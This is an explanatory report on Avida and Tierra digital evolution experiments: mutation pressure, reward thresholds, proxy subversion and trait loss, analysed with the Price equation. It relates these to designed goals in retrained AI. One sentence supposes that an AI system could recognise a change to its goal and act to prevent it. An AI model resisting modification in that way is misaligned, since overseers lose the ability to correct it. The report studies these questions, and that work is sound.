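# What digital evolution experiments show about designed goals persisting under selection

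## Digital organisms and what a designed goal means in them

Digital organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves, mutate, and compete for processor time or memory. Researchers in artificial life, the study of life-like systems that people build, have run populations of them since about 1990, mostly to answer questions in biology. Each experiment starts from a program called the ancestor, which a person usually writes by hand. The experimenter then controls the rules of the simulated world but does not edit the programs, so copying errors and competition determine what the population looks like thousands of generations later.

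The experiments also bear on whether a trait lasts under selection when a person builds it into a self-copying system or sets up a reward for it, though few of the experimenters had this question in mind. Developers who continually retrain AI systems, or let them modify themselves, face a version of the same problem. The answer is unusually easy to check in a digital organism because the researcher can read every genome and trace every mutation back to the ancestor.

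The field grew out of Core War, a game in which programs in a simplified assembly language compete to shut one another down inside a shared simulated memory. According to Ofria and Wilke in *Avida*, Steen Rasmussen noticed that the most successful programs copied themselves, and in 1990 he built a version whose copy command sometimes wrote a random instruction. The programs began copying code into each other until no proper self-replicator survived. Two later systems avoided that collapse. Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, built Tierra in 1991, and Chris Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown began work on Avida in 1993.

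### How an Avida run works

An organism in Avida consists of a genome, which is a list of instructions, and a virtual processor that executes them. The processor has three registers that each hold one 32-bit number, two stacks that store more numbers, and buffers for input and output. It also has four "heads", which are pointers to positions in the genome. One marks the instruction being executed, another marks where a jump will land, and the other two, a read head and a write head, are used for copying.

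The default language has 26 instructions, and any sequence of them will run, so a mutation can make a program useless but can't cause a syntax error. To jump, a program searches for a matching pattern of no-operations (instructions that do nothing by themselves) rather than using a line number, so the jump still works after an insertion shifts the code.

The default ancestor is 100 instructions long. According to *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* (Nelson and Sanford, 2011), about 15 of them do the copying, and the other 85 are no-operations, blank space in which mutations can build something. To reproduce, the program allocates empty memory at the end of its genome, then sets the read head to its first instruction and the write head to the start of the empty memory. It then runs the copy loop, in which one instruction copies whatever is under the read head to the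 write head and moves both heads forward one place, and a jump repeats this until the whole genome is copied. A divide instruction splits off the copy, which becomes a new organism with its own processor.

Variation arises because the copy instruction is designed to make errors. With a probability set by the experimenter, it writes a random instruction instead of the correct one, and Avida may also insert or delete an instruction at division. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used a shorter ancestor of 50 instructions, again with 15 for copying. They set the error rate at 0.0025 per instruction copied and the chances of an insertion and a deletion at 0.05 each, which gives 50 × 0.0025 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.225 expected mutations per copy. Most mutations are harmful or have no effect. Biologists call the steady degradation of working code by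 mutations mutation pressure, and every designed trait is exposed to it.

The organisms live on a grid of 60 by 60 cells, one to a cell, so there can be at most 3,600. A newborn is placed at random in one of the eight cells around its parent, or in some set-ups in the parent's own cell, and kills any organism already there. By default, nothing else kills an organism. The organisms ultimately compete for space, and those that divide more often take more of it. Fitness here means the expected rate at which an organism leaves copies.

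### The reward table

Without added rewards, Avida would select for fast copying and little else. The experimenter changes this by rewarding organisms for computing logic functions. Every organism has a number called its merit, which sets its share of processor time, so an organism with twice its neighbour's merit executes twice as many instructions in the same period. A program can read in 32-bit strings, operate on them and output a result. If the result matches the correct answer for a rewarded function in all 32 positions, Avida multiplies the organism's merit by the bonus for that function. Avida gives this bonus however the organism computed the answer, but only once for each function.

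| Function | Output is 1 wherever | Fewest nand instructions needed (n) | Bonus (2ⁿ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | A is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | A and B are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | A and B are both 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR-NOT | A is 1 or B is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | A or B is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND-NOT | A is 1 and B is 0 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | A and B are both 0 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | A and B differ | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | A and B are equal | 5 | 32 |

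The language's only logic instruction is nand, and programs have to build every other function from it, which is why the bonus rises with n. Bonuses multiply, so an organism that performs all nine functions has 2²⁵ (about 33.6 million) times the merit of one that performs none.

Suppose that mutations have left one organism with input instructions, a nand and an output instruction in working order, so that it performs NAND. In the experiment by Lenski and colleagues, the ancestor executed 189 instructions to produce an offspring, and the average organism executes 30 instructions per "update", Avida's unit of time. The ancestral type therefore divides about every six updates. Computing NAND has no immediate effect on the mutant's speed, because Avida adjusts merit only at division. Parent and offspring then both start their next cycle with doubled merit. They run at nearly 60 instructions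 per update while their neighbours run at 30, so they divide about every three updates and overwrite adjacent cells twice as often as their neighbours do. The NAND performers spread until the slower type is gone. They then no longer have a speed advantage, because merit determines only each organism's share of a fixed total of instructions. But any descendant that loses NAND now runs at half the speed of the organisms around it, so selection maintains the function.

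Ofria and Wilke explain that rewards are delayed until division because otherwise mutants that performed tasks but never divided could take all the processor time and stop the whole population from replicating.

Lenski and colleagues followed one lineage mutation by mutation from an ancestor that performed no logic functions. EQU appeared at the 111th step. The mutation that produced it also destroyed AND, so merit was multiplied by 32 for the gain and divided by four for the loss, a net eightfold increase. Of the 60 instructions in that genome, 35 were necessary for EQU. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when every function in the table earned a bonus, but in none of another 50 when only EQU did. The small bonuses matter even to an experimenter who cares only about EQU, because they keep simpler functions in the population long enough for mutations to build on them.

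### Tierra, where nobody pays for tasks

Tierra has no reward table. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) seeded a "soup" of 60,000 memory locations with one hand-written program of 80 instructions. The program finds its beginning and end by searching for marker patterns, calculates its length from their addresses, allocates a block of that size, calls a copy procedure and divides. Ray designed it only to replicate itself.

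Two parts of the operating system determine how programs compete. The "slicer" gives each program a slice of processor time in turn. The "reaper" begins killing programs once the memory is about 80 per cent full, a level the first program's descendants reach at around 375 individuals. It takes programs from the top of a queue. Newborns join at the bottom and errors in execution move a program upwards, so old and faulty programs tend to die first. A program can write only inside its own memory, but it can read and execute its neighbours' code, which parasites soon evolved to do. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015) says that write protection, which Avida also has, made prolonged evolution possible after Core War but isolated the programs from each other.

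Fitness in Tierra depends on how many copies a program makes before the reaper kills it. If all programs get equal slices of processor time, shorter ones finish copying sooner, and genomes shrink. Ray could change this by making the slice grow with genome length raised to a power he chose. A power of one favours no particular size, and a higher power favours large programs. The designer of Tierra therefore still influences what selection favours, without naming a task.

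Ray left a task list out of Tierra on principle. He argued that organisms cannot "invent their own fitness functions" when the simulator copies them and applies preset criteria, and that such artificial selection "can never be as creative as natural selection". Adami, by contrast, was interested in rewarding specific tasks. In 1992 he gave Tierra's programs extra processor cycles for adding numbers together, and the limits he met led to Avida.

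Stepney (2025), in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, similarly separates evolving systems driven by an externally supplied fitness, such as performance on a task, from those driven by an internal process of survival. This report uses "breeder selection" when people set the criteria and decide what gets copied, and "ecosystem selection" when the environment does the selecting without anyone deciding. Tierra lies near the ecosystem end. Avida with its reward table is a mixture, since the researcher decides what earns processor time, but the programs copy themselves and nobody picks the survivors. People disagree about which term better fits AI systems.

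### Open-ended evolution

Ray wanted Tierra to produce more than programs that copied themselves quickly. He was willing to call a system living if it replicated itself and was capable of open-ended evolution. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* uses Tim Taylor's definition of open-ended evolution, in which the system's components continue to evolve new forms rather than stopping at some optimal or stable position.

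Open-endedness has proved hard to define more precisely. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, report that a workshop on the subject found no single test for it. They list four things a system might keep generating: interesting new kinds of entities and interactions, improvements in the capacity to evolve, major transitions (separate replicators joining into a larger one), and new meanings. They concede that "interesting" is vague and subjective. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) treats open-endedness as a matter of degree, and *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) still finds no full consensus on a definition.

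Ray called evolution in Tierra open-ended, and Ofria and Wilke describe evolution in digital organisms the same way, but measurements give the claim less support. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish took the programs from a Tierra run of six billion instructions, with the slicer set to be neutral as to genome size, and estimated how much of each genome affected behaviour. Genomes grew from 80 instructions to as many as 526, but their complexity did not increase. The 80-instruction ancestor had 62 sites at which any mutation changed its behaviour, while a 397-instruction program from the second half of the run had 28. Standish admits that the run was not especially long. Avida populations have grown more complex, but in an environment that its designers had enriched with a list of rewarded tasks. Once a population performs all nine functions, there are no further tasks to reward,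 and in Nelson and Sanford's default runs fitness levelled off as the functions spread.

Stepney takes a stricter definition of open-endedness from Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues, which requires a system to keep producing novelties that change the model used to describe it. A simulation cannot qualify if its fixed code lays out all the possibilities in advance. Programs that rewrite code might qualify, and digital organisms do alter their genomes, but the instruction set and memory rules in Tierra and Avida stay as their designers set them. Calling either system open-ended therefore seems generous. Tierra produced ecological relations that nobody had written in, then apparently ran short of new ones, while Avida finds many ways to perform a short list of tasks. *Genesis* (2026) presents a platform for studying systems without any fitness function and describes the effects of removing fitness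 completely as uncharted, although Tierra had done without a task list 35 years earlier.

This limits what we can learn from the experiments about designed traits. In a population that has exhausted its possibilities, a trait that has survived so far will meet few new competitors. It might fare worse where new ways of getting copied keep appearing, but neither system sustains those conditions for long.

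### Three meanings of "designed"

A designed trait in these systems may be one that somebody wrote into the ancestor's code, one that earns a reward under the reward table, or one that the experimenter meant the table to reward. The code, the table and the intention can differ even when a careful experimenter tries to make them agree.

Ray designed the copy procedure in Tierra's ancestor and wrote it by hand. No reward specifically protected it, and some descendants, 45 instructions long, lacked it entirely and ran a neighbour's copy procedure instead. In Avida, by contrast, the EQU function carries the largest bonus, but the ancestor cannot perform it. Lenski and colleagues had written a 19-instruction program for EQU by hand but kept it out of the ancestor. The 23 populations that evolved EQU each did so with a different implementation, and the median number of necessary instructions was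 28.

In an early version of Avida that used 16-bit inputs, the designers wanted programs that computed logic functions, but the reward table credited any matching output. Programs that guessed at random soon filled the population, because guessing often took less time than computing. Ofria and Wilke remark that the organisms had solved the problem they were given, "only that it wasn't the problem we had thought we were giving." The designers fixed this by lengthening the inputs to 32 bits. If all strings are equally likely, a blind guess at a particular 16-bit answer succeeds once in 65,536 tries, and at a 32-bit answer once in about 4.3 billion.

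The designed goal, then, is the outcome the designer wanted, here computation. The measurable quantity that selection acts on in its place is a proxy, here a matching output. Three things can happen to a designed trait over a run:

- Persistence: the population goes on performing the trait over many generations. The code behind it may change completely in the meantime. Studies need a cut-off, and Nelson and Sanford, for instance, count a function as established when at least half the population performs it.
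- Loss: the trait disappears from the population or dwindles to a few carriers. Mutation pressure can cause this, as can random drift (change in a trait's frequency by chance) or selection for organisms that do without the trait.
- Subversion: behaviour evolves that satisfies the proxy and defeats the designer's intention.

A designed goal can seem to persist when the organisms have actually subverted it. A researcher who only counted rewarded outputs in the 16-bit version would have recorded the logic functions as present and widespread. Ofria and Wilke recommend stepping through some of the evolved programs instruction by instruction, because some cases of cheating will be harder to spot than this one.

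### Functions without represented goals

An organism that performs EQU has EQU as a function, in the sense that biologists say organs have functions. The instructions for EQU are there because earlier programs containing them got more processor time and left more copies. The organism also has dispositions, since it will produce a certain output when given certain inputs. But EQU is not its goal, because nothing inside it represents EQU, reward or offspring as an outcome to aim at. Its registers and stacks hold the numbers it is working on, and the reset at division clears them. The reward table is in a configuration file outside every genome.

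When a mutation destroys EQU, the program it occurs in does nothing to prevent it. The damaged program keeps running as before, and selection acts only afterwards, as the program leaves fewer copies. Unlike a digital organism, an AI system may represent a goal, and it could in principle recognise that a proposed change would alter that goal and act to prevent the change.

Some would draw the line less sharply. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for treating a system as if it had beliefs and aims because this makes it easier to understand. Stepney asks who can say when an artificial system is "really" intentional if the stance works well for it. She also points to work that places agency on a spectrum. Ofria and Wilke themselves write of organisms that "exploit" the designers' mistakes. This shorthand does little harm, provided nobody concludes from it that the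 program would defend the trait.

The experimenters seldom asked about goals. Lenski and colleagues addressed Darwin's difficulty in explaining organs as complex as the eye. In *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2013) examine how webs of hosts and parasites form, and they describe Avida as the most widely used digital system for studying evolution. Speed was a large part of the appeal. Ofria and Wilke put 10,000 organisms through 20,000 generations in a day on a desktop computer, whereas a comparable experiment with bacteria had taken more than a decade. Such studies measure how common a function is, how fast programs copy themselves and which instructions a function depends on, so any conclusion about whether designed goals persist has to be inferred from those measurements. Ofria and Wilke also say that questions put to digital organisms "must be about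 how evolution works in general", or about how people can harness it.

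## How strong selection must be to keep a trait

Whether a population keeps a trait depends on how many more offspring the carriers leave than their rivals, and on how often copying errors break the trait on its way to those offspring. An equation that George Price published in 1970 puts both into one line. In words, the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next is the trait's covariance with relative fitness, plus the average change in transmission from parent to offspring. In symbols:

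Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is a parent's value for the trait and z̄ is the population average. Relative fitness, w, is the number of offspring a parent leaves divided by the average number, and Δz is the offspring's value minus the parent's. The covariance is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. E is an average over all parents, weighted by w because the copying errors of parents with many offspring reach more of the next generation.

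In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) calls the covariance the selection term and the rest the transmission term. The equation follows from definitions alone, so it holds for anything that leaves copies, such as successive versions of a language model. For the same reason, it can't be used to forecast anything without the rates.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 organisms, 500 carry a trait. Carriers leave 20 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, but copying errors destroy the trait in 10 per cent of those offspring, and no lineage regains it. If each non-carrier leaves one offspring on average, the non-carriers leave 500 and the carriers leave 600. With perfect copying, carriers would then make up 600 of 1,100 organisms, or 54.5 per cent, so selection alone adds 4.5 percentage points. But 60 of the 600 are born without the trait, which lowers the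 carriers' share by 5.5 points, to 49.1 per cent.

The trait's share keeps falling until it reaches 40 per cent. At that level, 400 carriers in a population of 1,000 leave 480 offspring, 48 of which lose the trait, and the remaining 432 are 40 per cent of the new total of 1,080. A rarer trait rises towards the same level, going from 10 per cent to 10.6 per cent in one generation. Carriers can increase their share only by outbreeding non-carriers, so their reproductive advantage has less effect as the trait spreads, while the errors remove the trait from a tenth of their offspring however common it is.

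If the loss rate doubles to 20 per cent, 100 carriers leave 120 offspring, of which 96 keep the trait and 24 lose it. Since 100 non-carriers leave 100 offspring, the next generation has 96 carriers and 124 non-carriers. The carriers' share falls from 50 per cent to 43.6 per cent in one generation and drops below 1 per cent after 67 generations, although each carrier still leaves more offspring than a non-carrier does.

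The general condition takes only a few steps. Let s be the carriers' advantage (0.2 here), u the loss rate and p the carriers' share of the population. Give carriers z = 1 and everyone else z = 0. The selection term is then sp(1 − p)/(1 + sp), and the transmission term is −u(1 + s)p/(1 + sp). They cancel when s(1 − p) = u(1 + s), which gives a settled share of

p = 1 − u(1 + s)/s

This is above zero only if s is greater than u(1 + s), or, after rearranging,

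s > u/(1 − u)

To persist, a trait with a loss rate of 10 per cent must give an advantage of more than 11.1 per cent, and a trait with a loss rate of 20 per cent must give more than 25 per cent. When the loss rate is small, the required advantage is only slightly larger.

Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005) reach the same condition for viruses in *Quasispecies Made Simple*. In their model, a genotype persists only while its fitness, multiplied by the fraction of its offspring that escape mutation, exceeds the same product for its rival. They call the point where the two products are equal the error threshold. The favoured type gets steadily rarer as the mutation rate rises towards this threshold, so the loss is less abrupt than the word "threshold" suggests. They also distinguish this loss from extinction, which happens only when no type can replace itself, so a population can lose a designed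 trait and otherwise thrive.

Their model and the example above both leave out back mutation, in which a copying error recreates the lost trait. Where that happens, the trait never quite disappears. Back mutation is common in Avida. When Nelson and Sanford ran 20 populations with no rewards, the simple function NOT appeared in every one and reached an average peak of 2.7 per cent of the organisms. A "lost" function in Avida has usually fallen to the low level that new mutations maintain.

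*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) uses the Price equation to show that a population's average fitness can only rise or stay level without mutation, but that appreciable mutation removes this guarantee. In the example with 10 per cent loss, a population made up entirely of carriers would have an average fitness of 1.2, counting a non-carrier as 1, but copying errors keep the average at 1.08.

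### What Nelson and Sanford measured

Avida's default bonuses at least double an organism's merit, and Nelson and Sanford argued that mutations in living things seldom have effects nearly as large. To find out how small a benefit could be before selection stopped responding to it, they replaced the reward table with uniform bonuses, so that each of the nine logic functions raised merit by the same proportion. They tested bonuses of 0, 1, 5, 7.5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 per cent.

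They ran two versions of the experiment, with 20 replicates of each. The first tested which functions a population could gain, starting from the usual ancestor with uniform bonuses in force from the start. The second tested which functions a population could keep. For this version, they first evolved populations under the default rewards, then continued the runs for another 10,000 generations under the uniform bonuses.

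Nelson and Sanford counted a function as present in a population only if half the organisms had it. By that measure, populations neither gained nor kept any function at benefits of 7.5 per cent or less. At 25 per cent, they gained an average of 5.8 of the nine functions and kept an average of 7.65. Nelson and Sanford put the benefit at which selection secures half of the functions at about 20 per cent.

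Of these experiments, the runs that tested whether populations keep functions they already have come closest to a designer's problem. The experimenter still rewarded the functions, but they decayed when the reward was below a certain level. A reward of 5 per cent was too weak to keep any function in even half the organisms.

Even with the generous rewards of the default table, the functions that evolved in 30 runs ended up in an average of only 84.5 per cent of the organisms. Nelson and Sanford suspected mutation pressure, so they repeated the runs with the mutation rate cut from 0.85 to 0.5 per genome. The average rose to 90.0 per cent, and all nine functions became more common, five of them by a statistically significant margin. Slightly fewer functions evolved (8.2 against 8.6), which could be chance, though fewer mutations also give new functions fewer opportunities to arise.

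A bigger reward would hardly have helped, because the formula for the settled share approaches 1 − u as s grows very large. A reward lets carriers outbreed other organisms but doesn't change the fraction of their offspring born with the trait broken. Under the default table, NOT, which earns the smallest bonus, ended in 93 per cent of organisms, while EQU, which earns the largest, reached only 78 per cent. EQU takes far more code, so mutations have more places to break it.

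Even a reward above the threshold does not protect a function against every rival. The threshold applies to competition between carriers and organisms that differ only in lacking the trait. In one default run, around generation 6,580, a mutation produced XOR and apparently disabled NOT and AND. The change multiplied merit by 16 and divided it by eight, for a net doubling, and organisms with the mutation drove NOT and AND almost to extinction. A later mutation restored NOT within about 100 generations.

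### Random drift or mutation pressure

Nelson and Sanford attribute the low-reward results to random drift. Chance partly determines which organisms leave offspring and which ones a neighbour's newborn overwrites, and in a small enough population it outweighs a slight advantage. They cite the geneticist Motoo Kimura's rule that drift governs a mutation's fate when its effect on fitness is smaller than 1/(2N). N is the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population that would experience the same amount of drift.

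The numbers don't support this. With 3,600 organisms, 1/(2N) is about 0.014 per cent. Every function failed at a benefit of 7.5 per cent, which is more than 500 times larger, and the half-way point was more than 1,400 times larger. The effective size is probably below 3,600, since newborns land next to their parents and some lineages reproduce much faster than others, but it would have to be about seven organisms for 1/(2N) to reach 7.5 per cent.

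LaBar and Adami (2017), in *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*, count a population as large when its effective size exceeds the inverse of every selection coefficient (the fitness difference that a mutation makes). For a coefficient of 0.075, the inverse is about 13. Using Avida, they evolved 100 populations of 100 organisms and 100 populations of 10,000, took the most common genotype from each, and let it evolve for 1,000 generations in populations of 50, where random drift is strong. Genotypes from the large populations lost a median of 6 per cent of their fitness, and those from the small populations lost 1 per cent. The losses were greater in genotypes more exposed to harmful mutations with effects below 5 per cent. Even among 50 organisms, then, drift reduced fitness mostly through mutations with small effects, so it seems unlikely to outweigh a 7.5 per cent advantage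 among 3,600.

Random drift is even harder to accept as the explanation for the runs that tested whether populations kept functions they already had. Drift is most likely to eliminate a new function when only one organism carries it, because a neighbour may overwrite that organism before it divides. This may partly explain why populations at the 25 per cent benefit gained fewer functions than they kept. But a function that evolved under the default rewards typically starts the second phase with around 3,000 carriers, and chance alone would hardly ever eliminate so many organisms that all had an advantage.

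Mutation pressure fits better. The following calculation is rough and unpublished. In Nelson and Sanford's default runs, each copied instruction had a 0.0075 chance of being wrong, and an insertion and a deletion each occurred in 5 per cent of copies. Spreading the insertions and deletions over 100 instructions brings the total to 0.0085 mutations per site. The AND function requires at least nine instructions, executed in order, according to Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*. The chance that all nine are copied intact is 0.9915⁹, or 92.6 per cent, so about 7.4 per cent of copies lose the function. Putting u = 0.074 into the condition gives a threshold of 8.0 per cent.

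Ofria, Adami and Collier apply the same reasoning to whole genomes in *Selective Pressures on Genomes in Molecular Evolution*. They write that if every mutation is harmful, a genotype's true growth rate is its replication rate multiplied by the probability of an error-free copy. That probability is (1 − R)^L, where R is the error rate per instruction and L is the genome's length. For a single function, only the instructions it depends on matter, because errors elsewhere affect carriers and non-carriers equally.

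The table extends the calculation to EQU, using both the 19-instruction version that Lenski and colleagues wrote by hand and the evolved versions, which had a median of 28 necessary instructions. The last column uses Nelson and Sanford's cut-off of half the population, which requires s to be at least u/(0.5 − u).

| Function | Instructions that must stay intact | Copies that lose it | Benefit needed to persist at all | Benefit needed to stay in half the population |
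|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, minimum | 9 | 7.4% | 8.0% | 17% |
| EQU, hand-written | 19 | 15.0% | 18% | 43% |
| EQU, evolved median | 28 | 21.3% | 27% | 74% |

Because of their cut-off, Nelson and Sanford would have recorded a nine-instruction function with a benefit of 10 per cent as lost, even though it would settle in about 19 per cent of the population. Such a function would pass the cut-off at a benefit of 17 per cent, which is close to their half-way point near 20 per cent. At 7.5 per cent, only a function of four instructions or fewer could pass, which is consistent with their finding none.

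For the default runs, the calculation gives a version of EQU with 28 necessary instructions and a 32-fold bonus that should settle at 78 per cent of the population, which is what Nelson and Sanford observed. For the lower mutation rate it gives 86 per cent, and they observed 83. The exact match in the first case must be partly luck, because the figure of 28 comes from runs with a shorter ancestor and a lower error rate.

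Several simplifications could shift these thresholds by a few points either way. Some errors replace an instruction with another that works as well, and populations can evolve code that tolerates errors better, both of which lower the loss rate. Evolved functions often use more code than the minimum, which raises it. Kumawat and colleagues add that merit affects replication nonlinearly, so a 10 per cent bonus may not produce exactly 10 per cent more offspring.

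If mutation pressure causes traits to be lost, the reward a trait needs depends on how much code it occupies and how often that code is miscopied. Nelson and Sanford gave EQU the same bonus as NOT, although EQU is much easier to break. The calculation suggests that a range of bonuses would have changed which functions survived, though they thought it would not have changed their results appreciably. Avida's default bonuses grow with difficulty, which happens to compensate for harder functions being easier to break. The error rate matters just as much. At the rate Kumawat and colleagues used, 0.001 errors per instruction, a nine-instruction function needs a benefit of only about 0.9 per cent.

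Repeating the low-reward runs with different population sizes and mutation rates could settle whether random drift or mutation pressure sets the threshold. If drift does, halving the population should roughly double the threshold, and changing the mutation rate should matter little. If mutation pressure does, population size should make almost no difference, while a mutation rate of 0.5 per genome should lower the threshold for a nine-instruction function to about 4.6 per cent. Nelson and Sanford lowered the mutation rate only in runs with the default rewards. They interpret that result as favouring mutation pressure, which it does, so it is rather odd that they invoke random drift for the weaker rewards.

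There is some indirect evidence on population size. Bull and colleagues note that a finite population behaves much like an infinite one when its effective size multiplied by the mutation rate is well above 1. Here the product is about 266 (3,600 × 0.074). In *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005) competed fast-replicating Avida organisms against slower ones that tolerated mutations better, and looked for the mutation rate at which the slower type began to win. Across populations of 250 to 10,000, they found no significant overall effect of population size, although individual pairs varied a good deal. Those contests were between whole organisms, so they are only loosely relevant to the loss of a single function.

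### The dispute over genetic decay

Nelson and Sanford extended their conclusions to living things. They argued that slightly harmful mutations escape selection there too, that their build-up can erode biological functions and may end in extinction, and that this could matter for human health. Sanford has promoted a stronger form of the idea under the name "genetic entropy", which biologists dispute.

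The published replies address Sanford's later work rather than the Avida paper. In *The fundamental theorem of natural selection with mutations*, Basener and Sanford (2017) examined the statistician R. A. Fisher's theorem relating the growth of a population's average fitness to the variation in fitness within it. They argued that Fisher left out mutation. After adding it, they simulated populations in which only one mutation in a thousand was beneficial, and fitness declined.

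*Back to the fundamentals* (Hancock and Cardinale, 2024) replied in the same journal that Fisher's theorem already allows for differences between ancestors and descendants, and that Basener and Sanford's simulations give unrealistic results. *Fisher, Fitness, and the Fundamentals of Population Genetics* (Hancock, 2024), which describes Basener and Sanford as creationists, explains that the theorem follows from the Price equation when the trait is fitness itself, and that the equation's transmission term then covers mutation. Hancock and Cardinale also ran their own simulations for 50,000 generations, with 99 per cent of mutations harmful and the beneficial ones improving fitness by an average of only 0.001. The populations grew. Many harmful mutations spread to every member, but far more beneficial ones did.

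Both results depend on the mix of mutations the modellers chose, though Hancock and Cardinale took theirs from several empirical studies. Their simulations show that a population doesn't necessarily decline just because a large majority of mutations are harmful. They don't contradict the measurements in Avida, which can be right even if the conclusion about living things is wrong.

In a follow-up, Nelson and Sanford (2013) also questioned how closely Avida resembles life, comparing it with Mendel's Accountant, a simulation whose default settings are meant to model humans. They wrote in the abstract, quoted in the forum thread *Avida and Genetic Entropy*, that Avida's defaults have "virtually no parallel in biological systems". They were criticizing optimistic results from Avida, but the criticism applies equally to their own threshold, which they measured at Avida's default mutation rate.

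Their 2011 paper cites evidence against applying the threshold to living things. In an experiment with the bacterium *E. coli*, a mutation that raised fitness by only about 1.4 per cent spread through nearly the whole population in 2,000 generations.

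## What happens to traits that are no longer rewarded

Every bonus that Nelson and Sanford tried, except the zero setting, gave carriers of a function at least a small advantage. A trait can also lose its advantage entirely because the environment changes or the experimenter stops rewarding it, which biologists call relaxed selection. Organisms with and without the trait then leave equal numbers of offspring on average, so s is zero, and any loss rate u above zero will eventually remove the trait. Its share of the population shrinks by the fraction u each generation. At an error rate of 0.001 per instruction, copying errors break a nine-instruction function in about 0.9 per cent of offspring, and the carriers' share halves every 77 generations unless new mutations recreate the function.

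A trait can disappear faster than that if organisms gain something by dropping it. Many cave animals have lost their eyes and pigment, and Ostrowski (2005), in *Adaptation and Specialization in Biological and Digital Organisms*, contrasts two explanations for such losses. The first is mutation accumulation, in which mutations that damage eyes build up until the eyes are gone, because nothing removes them in a dark cave. The second is antagonistic pleiotropy, in which a mutation that improves one trait harms another. Such a mutation might sharpen an animal's other senses while weakening its eyes, or save the energy it would use on an organ it doesn't need. Darwin thought selection had helped to remove the eyes of burrowing rodents because eyes are prone to infection.

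More accurate copying protects an unrewarded trait better when the trait is being lost to accumulating mutations than when selection favours its loss. It slows the accumulation roughly in proportion, but when selection favours the loss, a single mutation that disables the trait can spread through the whole population.

### Telling the two causes apart

In Avida, a researcher can trace how a trait was lost, whereas a blind cave fish shows only that its eyes are gone. The researcher takes the most common genotype at the end of a run and follows its ancestry, parent by parent, back to the organism that founded the population. This sequence is called the line of descent, and most genotypes on it differ from their parent by a single mutation. In *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski (2015) ran each genotype on the line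 alone on a test processor. They recorded whether it could copy itself, how many instructions it executed to produce an offspring, and how often it performed each function. Those measurements give the genotype's fitness, and dividing that by its parent's fitness gives the effect of the mutation between them.

Suppose a parent executes 400 instructions per offspring and performs NOT, which is no longer rewarded. A mutation then breaks NOT. If the mutant still executes 400 instructions, the ratio of the parent's count to the mutant's is 1 and the mutation is neutral, so it must have spread by chance or because it shared a genome with a beneficial mutation. If the mutant skips the code for NOT and needs only 380 instructions, the ratio is 400/380, or about 1.05, and selection favoured the loss. A ratio below 1 means the mutation spread despite being harmful. Ostrowski classed both harmful and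 neutral mutations as mutation accumulation, because antagonistic pleiotropy concerns only beneficial ones.

The ratio doesn't distinguish a mutation that helps by speeding up EQU, and happens to break NOT, from one that helps by saving the time spent on NOT. Ostrowski counted both as antagonistic pleiotropy.

### Generalists that were paid only for EQU

Ostrowski first evolved ten "generalists" in an environment that rewarded all nine logic functions. Each performed six to nine of them, 7.3 on average, including EQU once per life cycle. She then founded ten populations from each generalist, each with 3,600 copies of it, and ran all 100 populations for 100,000 updates, rewarding only EQU. Organisms now earned the reward every time they performed EQU, and most populations evolved to perform it tens or hundreds of times per life cycle. Ostrowski published the experiment with Ofria and Lenski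 in 2007 as *Ecological specialization and adaptive decay in digital organisms*.

The evolved organisms performed fewer functions than their ancestors, but only seven of the 100 populations lost everything except EQU. The functions they lost depended on their ancestor. Populations descended from one generalist always kept OR and usually lost the rest, while those from another always kept both AND and OR. The functions that lasted tended to share code with EQU, so mutations that broke them also broke EQU.

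Ostrowski tested whether copying errors were frequent enough to destroy the surviving functions by running ten more populations with no rewards, even for EQU. All ten started from the generalist whose descendants had kept the most functions, and all ten lost every function. A trait that persists after its own reward ends may therefore depend on a reward for something else, and may disappear when that reward stops.

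The losses took place over thousands of generations. In later runs with the same mutation rate, Ostrowski and colleagues found that 100,000 updates lasted about 11,200 generations for descendants of one generalist and 2,800 for those of another, which spent longer on logic functions. Lines of descent in the EQU-only environment averaged about 142 steps, of which 4.7 permanently removed at least one function.

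Across all 100 populations, Ostrowski's counts add up to 470 steps that removed a function. Of these, 167 (36 per cent) were beneficial and the other 303 were neutral or harmful, so mutation accumulation accounts for most of the losses. But losses were beneficial more often than the steps that removed no function, of which only 24 per cent were beneficial. At that rate, about 112 of the 470 losses would have been beneficial instead of 167. The excess appeared in the descendants of eight of the ten generalists and was statistically significant in seven. It was largest in the populations that always kept AND and OR, where 20 of the 28 losses were beneficial.

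Her method probably understates the role of selection. If a population lost a function, regained it and lost it again, she counted only the final loss. The earlier losses she left out were more likely to involve beneficial mutations, which are more common early in a run, while the population is still adapting quickly.

Ostrowski also repeated the experiment at one-tenth and three times the original mutation rate. She adjusted the run length so that each line of descent contained a similar number of steps.

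| Mutations per genome copied | Length of run (updates) | Losses per population that selection favoured | Neutral or harmful losses per population | Share favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 1.92 | 2.76 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 1.67 | 3.03 | 36% |
| 0.3 | 33,000 | 1.38 | 3.20 | 30% |

The total number of losses was nearly the same at both mutation rates, at between 4.6 and 4.7 per population. A mutation rate ten times lower delayed the losses but didn't prevent them over a run ten times as long. Selection favoured a larger share of the losses at the lower rate, where beneficial mutations of every kind were more prominent. Ostrowski suspects that at high rates beneficial mutations interfere with one another by arising in competing lineages, or get stuck in genomes that also carry harmful mutations.

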